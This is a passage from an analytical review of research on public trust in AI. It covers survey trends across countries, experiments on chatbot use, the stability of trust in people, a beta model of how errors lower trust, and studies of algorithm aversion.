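The index may also have stayed flat because real effects cancelled out, with good results raising trust among some users while errors, or news about misinformation, lowered it among others. According to Elbrønd, some of the groups that use AI most are among the most sceptical. This may be because frequent users come across more errors, but the surveys cannot settle the question because each wave has new respondents, as SDU's *Citizens, digitalisation, and AI (CDAI)* makes clear. Unlike the index, another Danish measure did rise. The consulting firm PwC, whose figures Lucau and colleagues cite, found that the share of Danes with a positive attitude to AI grew from 37% to 46% between 2024 and 2026.

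*Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between using AI and trusting it among individuals, in a Danish survey of 514 adults from August and September 2024. Only 18% agreed that they could trust generative AI, 36% disagreed, and most of the rest chose the midpoint. The researchers fitted a probabilistic graphical model, which connects two answers only if they remain related after accounting for all the others. In this model of 29 variables, experience with tools such as ChatGPT had no connection to trust. People who recognised the limits of generative AI had less trust in its reliability.

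This result is weaker than it sounds, because the method leaves out any link that does not improve the fit by more than a set penalty. With 514 respondents, a modest link between experience and trust could easily be left out. But in earlier results from the same project, which covered seven countries and more than 4,000 people, those who used generative AI to search for scientific information trusted it more and were also more aware of its limitations.

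Comparisons between countries don't support the idea that use creates trust either. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest and lowest shares in the European Union, yet Romanians trust AI at least as much as Danes do. However, Gillespie and colleagues found that regular use of AI of any kind was slightly higher in Romania (62%) than in Denmark (57%), though their sample included many graduates.

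### Reading about AI

The experience account also covers what people hear. Nikolova and Angrisani ran an experiment on this, published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics as *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025). In March and April 2024 they invited 2,143 members of the Understanding America Study, a panel that represents American adults, and analysed the answers of 1,491. A random half read three short texts about advances in AI, and the other half read three about advances in science without AI:

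| Field | Text about AI | Text without AI | Trust in the AI advance compared with the other, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, before trials in people | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The role of oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love | −1.22 |

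After reading each text, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they trusted the advance based on the information given. They trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. Controlling for age, sex, race, income, education and earlier awareness of AI or science barely changed the gaps. In medicine, the gap came almost entirely from women, who trusted the cancer software about 0.35 standard deviations less than the mRNA treatment, compared with 0.03 for men.

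The experiment can't show that learning about AI lowers trust in it, because nobody rated AI without first reading a text, so there is no baseline for comparison. It does show that Americans trust news of an AI advance less than other science news, but the texts differed in more than whether they were about AI. A chatbot companion is a product with an obvious potential for harm, while a finding about how babies hear rhythm doesn't require readers to do anything. The gap is smallest between the two medical texts, which are the most alike because both describe a new way to fight cancer.

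Participants also rated how well they understood each advance, how far it could benefit humanity, and how afraid or excited it made them. Nikolova and Angrisani estimated how much of each gap these four ratings explained. Together, the four accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. Understanding alone accounted for only 1% of the gap in medicine, 7% in language and 10% in relationships. Excitement, fear and expected benefit accounted for most of what the four explained. These estimates assume that the reactions led to trust, though people may also feel excited about an advance because they trust it.

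Explaining AI better may therefore do little for trust, and the evidence linking knowledge to trust is mixed. In Lai and colleagues' survey, AI literacy had by far the strongest link with trust, at 0.69 standard deviations. But *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found more caution among people with a deeper technical understanding, as did the Danish survey among people who recognised the limits of generative AI. The Chinese respondents rated their own literacy, which measures confidence as much as knowledge. People who feel they understand AI may trust it more than people who actually know how it fails.

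### Working with a chatbot

Only randomly assigning people to use AI or not removes selection effects, and two experiments did this in 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. For three work-like tasks, participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing texts and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

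People in the ChatGPT group were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. The researchers had predicted that users would become more negative about AI. Users didn't think their own jobs were at greater risk, but their answers moved to the left on social policy. The researchers suggest this may be because users expected other workers to suffer.

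This is better evidence for an effect of use than any of the surveys, though it measures attitudes, not willingness to rely on AI. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, so the result may not hold for people who avoid chatbots, who are the people wider adoption would bring in. Some of the encouraged group may have done the tasks without ChatGPT, and some of the others may have used it secretly, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of use. If 80% of the encouraged group and 10% of the other group had used it, for example, the effect of use would be the measured difference divided by 0.7.

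A smaller trial found a narrower effect. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, assigned 220 people in April 2023 either to a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or to none. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot, more likely to enjoy it, and more critical and realistic about its abilities. It also reduced fear of AI in medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative areas, and it didn't change hope about what AI could do for society.

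The two results may be more compatible than they seem. If half of the 220 people in the smaller trial talked to the chatbot, that trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The British experiment could detect differences less than half that size, so it might have detected a modest effect on views of AI in general that the smaller trial missed.

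In a third study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) measured 60 people's general trust in automation before they used a chatbot and their trust in that chatbot afterwards. The averages on a five-point scale were 3.57 and 3.85, and the paper concludes that the interaction increased trust. But someone may distrust automation in general and still trust one helpful chatbot. Without a control group or a rating of the same chatbot beforehand, the difference of 0.28 could come entirely from the change in what people were rating.

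### Trust after longer use

A first conversation with a chatbot is a poor guide to what months of use will do, because first conversations tend to be easy ones. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes program code, first in a lecture and then in a longer project. The percentages imply a group of about 71 students. The same students answered each time, so the study can show who changed their minds:

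| | Trust rose | Trust stayed the same | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first use, in the lecture | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

After the lecture, far more students had gained trust in Copilot than had lost it. Three quarters of the students changed their minds during the project, but the numbers gaining and losing trust were almost equal. Of the students whose trust had risen in the lecture, 49% trusted Copilot even more after the project and 40% trusted it less. Even so, students were more inclined after the project to agree that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's.

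This pattern fits the experience account better than a steady rise would. Students with different projects and skills presumably got different results, so their trust diverged. This divergence may also explain why average trust can stay flat while use grows, as in Denmark. The study has no comparison group, so some of the change may come from people answering the same question differently the second time. Programming students can also check code more easily than most users can check an answer about their health.

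*ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI*, a trade report, describes a survey that questioned people twice. Among those who could not say at first whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, people who had used or tried ChatGPT were more likely to move towards seeing benefits. Among those who already had a view, people who had used it were less likely to become unsure. Overall opinion became slightly more cautious over the same period. ChatGPT use was not assigned at random, so undecided people who chose to try it may already have been leaning in its favour. Still, the result is plausible, since a first experience should matter most to someone without an opinion.

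### One system, similar systems or "AI"

The experiments leave it unclear what people are rating when their trust in "AI" changes. Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is not one thing, and that researchers should ask which system people trust and what they trust it to do. The reasons for trust differ between systems. A meta-analysis they cite found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but more strongly for algorithms in general and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. A preprint comparing 20 systems found that performance was the better indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and moral qualities for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

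If they are right, a good experience should increase trust only in systems that people judge on similar grounds. Schmidt and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since fear of medical AI fell after a conversation with a chatbot while fear of more speculative uses did not. In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT changed people's answers about AI and humanity. This may not be a counterexample, because people who have just used ChatGPT may picture it when a question mentions "AI". Their answers would then become more favourable even if their trust in drones, hiring software and self-driving cars had not changed.

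Trust can vary even within one system. Respondents in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references. Lai and colleagues also drew on 68 interviews with students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One interviewee trusted AI for practical help with work but distrusted news written by AI. Another used AI drafts for low-stakes work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. When a survey asks such people how much they trust AI, they give an average of these judgements, and that average can shift because they have started using AI for easier tasks.

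The Chinese scale is meant to separate different reasons for trusting AI. Its instrumental items cover capability and stable performance, its relational items cover care and emotional understanding, and its transparency items cover whether people would trust the tools more if they explained themselves or gave sources. People who use AI more often have higher combined scores. But when Lai and colleagues included the three parts separately in one analysis, higher transparency scores were associated with less frequent use and a narrower range of uses.

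The wording explains this better than any dislike of transparency. Someone who strongly agrees that she would trust AI more if it gave sources may trust it very little now. These items measure a condition for trust, and people who insist on it have good reason to be cautious about using tools that don't meet it. Adding these items to the other two parts therefore obscures the link between use and present trust, which may well be stronger than 0.31.

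People cannot learn some of the reasons to trust or distrust an AI system by using it. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes finds out whether the recipes work, but not whether the company stores her questions, sells them or would admit to a fault. In Agergaard and colleagues' Danish survey, 43% agreed that generative AI welcomes users' engagement and 41% that its information is comprehensible, both of which users can judge in the first few minutes. Only 14% agreed that it is reliable, which takes much longer to judge, and 9% that it puts users' well-being first, which users can judge by little except their opinion of the company.

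## How stable trust in AI is over time

Willingness to rely on AI fell by nine percentage points in two years across 17 countries. Trust in other people changes much more slowly. Even in Denmark, where it rose by an unusual amount, a nine-point change took more than eight years. Trust in other people therefore can't have caused the recent fall in trust in AI, though it may still help explain why some people trust AI more than others.

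### How slowly trust in people changes

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined whether American adults change their minds for good. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. The third interview matters most. People who have really changed their minds should repeat the answer they gave in the second interview, whereas people who misread the question or answered on a whim may well go back to their first answer. Kiley and Vaisey estimated:

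predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the more recent one. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had a settled view and sometimes strayed from it. The closer φ is to 1, the longer changes in people's answers last.

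For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. It was fairly high, at 0.62, for a question about whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If none of these changes had been lasting, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 are less than 1% of the sample. On whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change among respondents over 30. *How persistent is generalised trust?* (Dawson, 2019) similarly concluded from British data that people's generalized trust changes but tends to return to its long-term level.

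Four years may be too short to detect every change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the model's constant term absorbs it.

Sønderskov and Dinesen (2014), in *Danish Exceptionalism*, found that the share of Danes who say most people can be trusted rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009. Part of the increase came from generational replacement, because Danes born before 1930 trusted others less and fell from 30% of the population in 1980 to 10% in 2005. But even if they had been 25 points less trusting than everyone else, their declining share would have raised the average by only about 5 points. Trust rose almost in parallel in every birth cohort, so most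 of the increase happened within generations.

Sønderskov and Dinesen attribute the rise to better education, better state institutions and growing trust in those institutions. They also followed Danes interviewed in 1990, 1999 and 2008. People who trusted institutions more in one interview tended to trust other people more in the next, even after adjustment for their earlier trust in other people. The researchers found no effect in the other direction.

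Although the Danish population became more trusting, many people kept roughly the same position relative to others. After the same adjustments, those who had said that most people can be trusted had about 4.6 times the odds of saying so nine years later, compared with those who had not.

### The fall between 2022 and 2024

Gillespie and colleagues' repeated surveys show trust in AI changing much faster. The comparison covers AI in general, in healthcare and in human resources. It excludes generative AI because they asked about it only in 2024.

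| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most in Japan (from 43% to 21%) and Brazil (from 67% to 53%). Perceived trustworthiness fell most in Israel (from 68% to 52%) and South Africa (from 76% to 62%). Worry rose in 15 countries, including Brazil, where it went from 49% to 75%. Excitement about AI rose only in Korea, from 57% to 75%.

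The fall in Japan may be partly an artefact of the survey. On seven-point scales, Japanese willingness to rely on AI dropped from 4.0 to 3.3, while perceived trustworthiness hardly moved, from 4.5 to 4.4. The two scores are so closely correlated among individuals that one would expect them to fall together. A change in the translation or in who joined the panel could have lowered only one of them. Even without Japan, the average fall would still be about eight points.

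### Why a slow cause can't explain a fast fall

A person's trust in AI in a given year can be written, in simplified form, as:

trust in AI = common level that year + w × own generalized trust + everything else

If generalized trust stays the same, it contributes equally to trust in AI in both years, so something else must explain the fall. Suppose instead that generalized trust had fallen by about two percentage points in two years, as fast as it once rose in Denmark. In Montag and colleagues' German sample, the more trusting half of people were about 12 points more likely than the less trusting half to be in the upper half for trust in AI. At that rate, the two-point drop would lower trust in AI by about a quarter of a point. A nine-point drop in trust in AI would require 75 of every 100 people to stop trusting others.

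None of this affects w. If everyone's trust in AI drops by the same amount, people who trust others will still trust AI a little more than people who don't. The fall between 2022 and 2024 is evidence against generalized trust as a cause of change over time, but it provides almost no evidence about whether generalized trust helps explain why some people trust AI more than others.

In the country averages that Gillespie and colleagues published, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 in 2022 to 4.0 in 2024, but the correlation between the countries' scores in the two years is 0.92. India, China, Brazil and South Africa had the four highest scores both times. India scores above Germany because of a lasting difference between the two countries, such as income or expected benefits, while the average fell because of something that affected most of the 17 countries at about the same time.

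### Did use make people more realistic?

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that as people used AI more, they learned what it can and can't do, and so relied on it more carefully. If so, trust should have fallen most where use rose most. Their tables include the share of employees who use AI at work, which allows a rough test:

| Country | Employees using AI at work, 2022 and 2024 | Willingness to rely on AI (1–7), 2022 and 2024 |
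|---|---|---|
| United States | 37%, 66% | 4.2, 3.9 |
| Canada | 34%, 58% | 4.0, 3.6 |
| Korea | 51%, 67% | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Germany | 41%, 50% | 4.2, 3.6 |
| Brazil | 77%, 85% | 5.0, 4.4 |
| Japan | 49%, 51% | 4.0, 3.3 |
| Finland | 56%, 57% | 3.4, 3.4 |

Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the rise in use and the change in willingness is almost zero. Japan, Germany and Brazil, where willingness fell most, all had below-average increases in use. This is evidence against the researchers' interpretation, but it isn't conclusive, because with only 17 countries a true correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction could produce the same result. The question about use also changed slightly between the surveys, and use at work is only part of people's experience of AI.

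Weaker confidence in the rules doesn't explain the fall either. The average rating of current safeguards dropped by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI dropped by 0.3. The safeguards rating rose in Japan.

News coverage is a more plausible explanation for the fall in trust, because it reaches people whether or not they use AI. In Finland, where employee use hardly changed, average worry rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of five, and in Japan it rose from 2.8 to 3.1. But Gillespie and colleagues did not measure what respondents had read or watched, and trust did not fall more in the countries where worry rose more. If news caused the fall, that would still fit the experience account, which includes what people hear about AI, but not the narrower claim that people learned from their own use.

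The word "AI" may also have changed meaning. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change on questions whose object changes while the wording stays the same. Their highest φ was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch of the US government. It was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel, when the president changed and many respondents were therefore asked about a different person. It was 0.57 in the 2010 to 2014 panel, when Barack Obama was president throughout.

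Someone asked about AI may have thought of a voice assistant or a film robot in 2022 and of ChatGPT in late 2024. Gillespie and colleagues gave respondents a definition and an example of a particular use, which probably limited this problem. Trust also varies with the use in question. In 2024, the gap between trust in AI in hiring and trust in AI in healthcare was ten points, about as large as the two-year fall. Breaking down the trend by use would help to test whether the fall reflects a change in what people understand by "AI". If it does, trust should have fallen more for "AI systems" in general than for AI in healthcare, which is a more specific description.

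### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Two surveys can't show whether trust slid steadily or dropped all at once. An annual American series shows a sudden change, though it measures feelings about the spread of AI and not trust. These are the figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026):

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
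|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The later differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The questionnaire notes from Pew Research Center (2026) show that Pew began interviewing some respondents by telephone only after June 2024, so telephone interviews can't have caused the 2022–2023 change.

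Americans' concern about AI jumped once and has stayed level for three years, even as use spread. This pattern fits a reaction to an event, such as the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the publicity that followed, better than an effect of use. If use had made people more concerned, concern should have kept rising.

A second American series gives more support to the idea of growing realism. Gallup's (2026) survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The news site Semafor reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%, and that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think so. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), younger adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI, so the group with the most experience turned against it most. But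 Gallup found that young people had also become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs. Since they have long careers ahead of them, fear for their prospects could explain the change without any disappointment with the tools.

In Europe, one older measure of attitudes to AI has changed about as slowly as trust in people. According to Eurobarometer figures cited by Lucau and colleagues, the share of people with a positive view of robots and AI at work rose by 4 percentage points in Denmark and fell by 4 in Romania between 2017 and 2024. That is an average change of little more than half a point a year, though there could have been larger swings in between.

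Americans' views of AI are a poor guide to views in the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In the United States, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% saw AI's current effect on society as negative and 10% as positive, while most saw it as mixed. Neither result comes with an earlier figure, so they can't show whether views are improving or getting worse.

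### How much the question matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five recent American surveys about AI. All five found more negative than positive views, but the percentages varied with the wording. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it, as 37% did in Pew's survey, and fewer give the positive answer. Only 9% gave the positive answer in both Pew's survey and Gallup's. YouGov's February poll asked directly about trust, and 35% of Americans said they trust AI at least a fair amount, while 58% said they trust it little or not at all.

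Results within one survey can differ depending on whether people are asked about AI's effect on society or on themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. When asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Comparing answers to the personal question from one year with answers to the question about society from the next could therefore suggest a fall in confidence that had not happened.

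Whether a survey offers a "not sure" option can also affect trends in measured trust. A Pew researcher told the podcast 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some questions about AI. If a survey dropped that option, those people would have to choose another answer, and the published trend would jump even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Does each person's answer stay the same?

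In Pew's surveys, 51% of Americans were concerned about AI in 2024 and 50% in 2025. This could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that a quarter of adults became more concerned and another quarter less. People have settled views of AI in the first case, while in the second their views depend on their recent experiences.

About as many of the programming students who used GitHub Copilot lost trust in it during their project as gained it, which is close to the second case. The survey that asked people twice about AI in healthcare also found individual changes, mainly among those who had been undecided. But the students rated a single product, and Kiley and Vaisey warn that two interviews can't separate a lasting change from a passing one.

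Pew could easily go further, because its respondents belong to a standing panel. It could apply Kiley and Vaisey's model to everyone who has answered the question about concern and excitement in three different years. A value of φ near 0.5 would mean that people have a settled view of AI and stray from it only temporarily, as adults do with trust in strangers. A value near 1 would mean that they are still making up their minds. Pew would also have to report the model's constant, because a jump like the one in 2023 would hardly affect φ if it moved most people in the same direction.

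## How a single error changes trust

A user who has seen a translation program work hundreds of times has good reason to take one mistake lightly, while a first-time user has almost nothing else to judge it by. Research on trust in automation expresses this with a simple formula for how experience changes a person's trust in one system. The formula doesn't cover whether distrust spreads to other systems, but it helps show where a general readiness to trust people could matter.

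### Counting successes and failures

In the beta model, a person's trust is a/(a + b), where a is the number of successes she has in mind and b is the number of failures. Trust ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and each new outcome adds to one of the two counts. The model is named after the beta distribution, a statistical curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the two counts. Someone who has never used a system still has expectations, perhaps from friends or the news, and the model represents these as a few imaginary successes and failures.

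Suppose that two people both start with trust of 0.60. A new user has 3 successes and 2 failures in mind, and a long-standing user has 30 and 20. Then the system fails once:

| | New user (3, 2) | Long-standing user (30, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After a failure that counts as much as a success | 3/6 = 0.50 | 30/51 = 0.59 |
| After a failure that counts five times as much | 3/10 = 0.30 | 30/55 = 0.55 |

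One might expect the long-standing user to need fewer successes to get back to 0.60, since she has less ground to make up. She doesn't. If a failure counts w times as much as a success and p is the starting trust, then s successes restore trust when

(a + s)/(a + b + w + s) = p

Because a equals p × (a + b), the old counts cancel out, which leaves

s = w × p/(1 − p)

If a failure counts five times and trust starts at 0.60, both users need 7.5 successes (s) to restore their trust. Trust of 0.60 corresponds to 1.5 successes for every failure, so each extra failure takes 1.5 more successes to offset. Long experience limits how far trust falls but doesn't reduce the number of successes needed to restore it.

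High trust takes longer to restore. When trust starts at 0.90, recovering from the same failure takes 45 successes. A daily weather forecast could provide them in seven weeks, but software that reads a patient's yearly scan would need decades. Someone who stops using the system after the error sees no further successes, so her trust does not recover.

If the system keeps failing at a constant rate, the starting counts matter less over time. For a system with success rate r, trust settles at r/(r + w × (1 − r)), where w is the weight of a failure relative to a success. Someone who weights failures and successes equally ends up with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. Someone who counts each failure as five ends up at 0.64 for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 0.32 for one that is right 70% of the time.

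Weighting errors more heavily than correct answers can be sensible if trust means willingness to rely on a system and not just an estimate of its accuracy. If an error does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good, relying on the system is worthwhile only when it is right more than five times in six. At exactly that rate, a formula that counts each error five times as heavily as a correct answer gives a trust score of 0.50.

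Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones while checking their images for threats, and the drones gave warnings that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Over about an hour, participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang estimated each person's starting counts and weights for success and failure separately. For most people, failures had a larger weight than successes.

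The beta model's predictions typically missed the reported trust by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. To make the comparison fair, Guo and Yang gave all three models the drones' record of successes and failures but left out the other information the older models normally use, which may have handicapped them. The beta model also received each participant's trust reports from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that.

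Guo and Yang's model did not fit every participant. Some participants' trust rose and fell in ways the drones' record didn't explain, and four reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang suggest that these patterns may reflect personality, including a general tendency to trust machines, but they did not test this.

### Where generalized trust could enter

General trust in other people may set a person's starting level of trust in AI, in which case its influence should fade with use. In Japan, the gap in trust in AI between a trusting and a distrustful respondent was 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person's starting trust has the weight of five outcomes, a single failure that counts as much as five ordinary outcomes halves the gap. Twenty equally weighted outcomes would instead shrink it to 0.014. Surveys should then find the link between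 trust in people and trust in AI mainly among those who have hardly used AI.

General trust in other people could affect how firmly a person holds her first opinion of an AI system. A trusting person might hold that opinion as if she had seen 50 outcomes rather than five, and would then react less to early errors. General trust could also change how much weight she gives a failure. The difference between trusting and distrustful people would then last, because that weight determines where trust settles. Or general trust could have no role, and people would differ only in what they had experienced or heard.

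Trusting people might forgive an AI's error more readily than others do, or they might feel more betrayed by it. In the beta model, a failure lowers trust by p × w/(a + b + w), where p is the starting level of trust, a and b are the successes and failures a person has in mind, and w is the number of times the new failure counts. If a + b and w are the same for everyone, people who start with more trust lose more. With five outcomes in mind and a failure that counts five times, someone who starts at 0.70 falls by 0.35, while someone who starts at 0.60 falls by 0.30. To show that trusting people felt betrayed, researchers would therefore have to find a larger loss than the higher starting level predicts.

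### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that bad news affects trust more than good news does. His paper *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) drew on a study in which participants read 45 possible news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) re-analysed the ratings on a scale from −7 to 7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect.

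Some of the asymmetry between bad and good news comes from what researchers compare. Many of the 45 items described single events, such as an accident, and others described policies, such as careful training of employees. Eiser and White found that bad news had about twice the effect of good news for events (5.10 against 2.50), but the difference was much smaller for policies (4.35 against 3.64). In a new study designed to compare events with policies, the difference disappeared for policies (1.68 against 1.69 on a shorter scale) but remained for events (1.55 against 0.83). Eiser and White advise organisations that want more trust to announce policies that govern many cases instead of advertising individual successes.

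Prior attitudes also affect how much news changes trust. When Eiser and White described 12 similar events as news about either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, bad news had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed more favourably. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People clearly for or against it interpreted events in line with their views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect, so the asymmetry principle seems to hold best for the undecided.

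The surveys found that distrustful people respond mainly to bad news, but the beta model with fixed weights predicts that they respond mainly to good news. If someone remembers 1 success and 4 failures, one more success raises her trust from 0.20 to 0.33, while one more failure of equal weight lowers it only to 0.17. The weight of a failure must therefore depend on the opinion a person already has.

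In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues found the same for trust in the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry beforehand trusted it less after both good and bad news, and those who distrusted the nuclear industry considered bad news more informative than good. This is some evidence that trusting people forgive more, but it concerns institutional trust. Someone may trust strangers and distrust nuclear companies, so the result doesn't show that generalized trust protects a company or a system after an error.

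Participants in most of these studies also reacted to invented news, and people may be poor at predicting how much an event would change their minds. Eiser and two other colleagues had a better test because they happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition to new plants, and to an existing plant about 16 kilometres from respondents, increased modestly. People's attitudes before the accident still predicted their attitudes afterwards very well.

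### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how errors affect trust in algorithms. Its title refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. The algorithms it tested were statistical models much simpler than today's AI systems. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. Some saw how well the model forecast the success of 15 past students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the true results, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

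The model was more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts correlated with students' actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' own. Yet participants who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they had. The result also held in a task about airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as people did, and when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

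Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5:

| Study | Model, forecasts not seen | Model, forecasts seen | Human, forecasts not seen | Human, forecasts seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, against oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Air travel, against oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Air travel, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, against another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

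Across the four studies, seeing the forecasts lowered participants' confidence in the model by 0.37 points on average and in the human by 0.16. But participants started with more confidence in the model, and in the two studies about students they ended with almost equal confidence in both. Part of the drop was a reasonable correction, since the model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average. Still, it was unreasonable to end up with no more confidence in the model than in the human, because the model was more accurate. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human.

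The experiments show the effect of 10 or 15 forecasts, not of one error. Participants also chose only once, so the design could not show whether they would have returned to the model. Experiments with repeated choices suggest that many would have. Michel and Siegrist cite a study by Germann and Merkle in which participants chose ten times between an investment algorithm and a human fund manager. At equal fees, 56% chose the algorithm at first, 44% about halfway through and 63% at the end. Participants based their choices on returns and did not penalize the algorithm's mistakes more than the manager's.

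In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz had participants predict whether a share price would rise or fall in 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Their aversion to the algorithm declined as they received feedback, although they would typically have seen it fail about a dozen times. The feedback also gave them a better idea of their own forecasting ability. Trust in an algorithm and the choice to use it can therefore change for different reasons, since people may use a system more because they have learned how often they themselves are wrong.

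### Obvious mistakes and current AI

Researchers now often use "algorithm aversion" to mean either a reluctance to use algorithms, even without having seen them fail, or a loss of trust after errors. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) describes the first as a softer form. Only the second bears on how people revise trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public rejected correct advice from an algorithm in 45% of cases, as did 44% of participants at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment did not measure trust before and after an error, so it provides little evidence on whether errors caused the rejections.

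The same caution applies to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of many studies. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not require attention to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. This aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found lower trust in AI in advanced economies.

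The most direct evidence on errors by current AI comes from *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman. Their four experiments studied blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants were more put off by these than by equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, whether a statistical model made them or a large language model working on a reasoning task. They reacted in much the same way to another person's blatant mistakes. One experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to that result too. Everett and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that trust in an algorithm falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks people consider easy.

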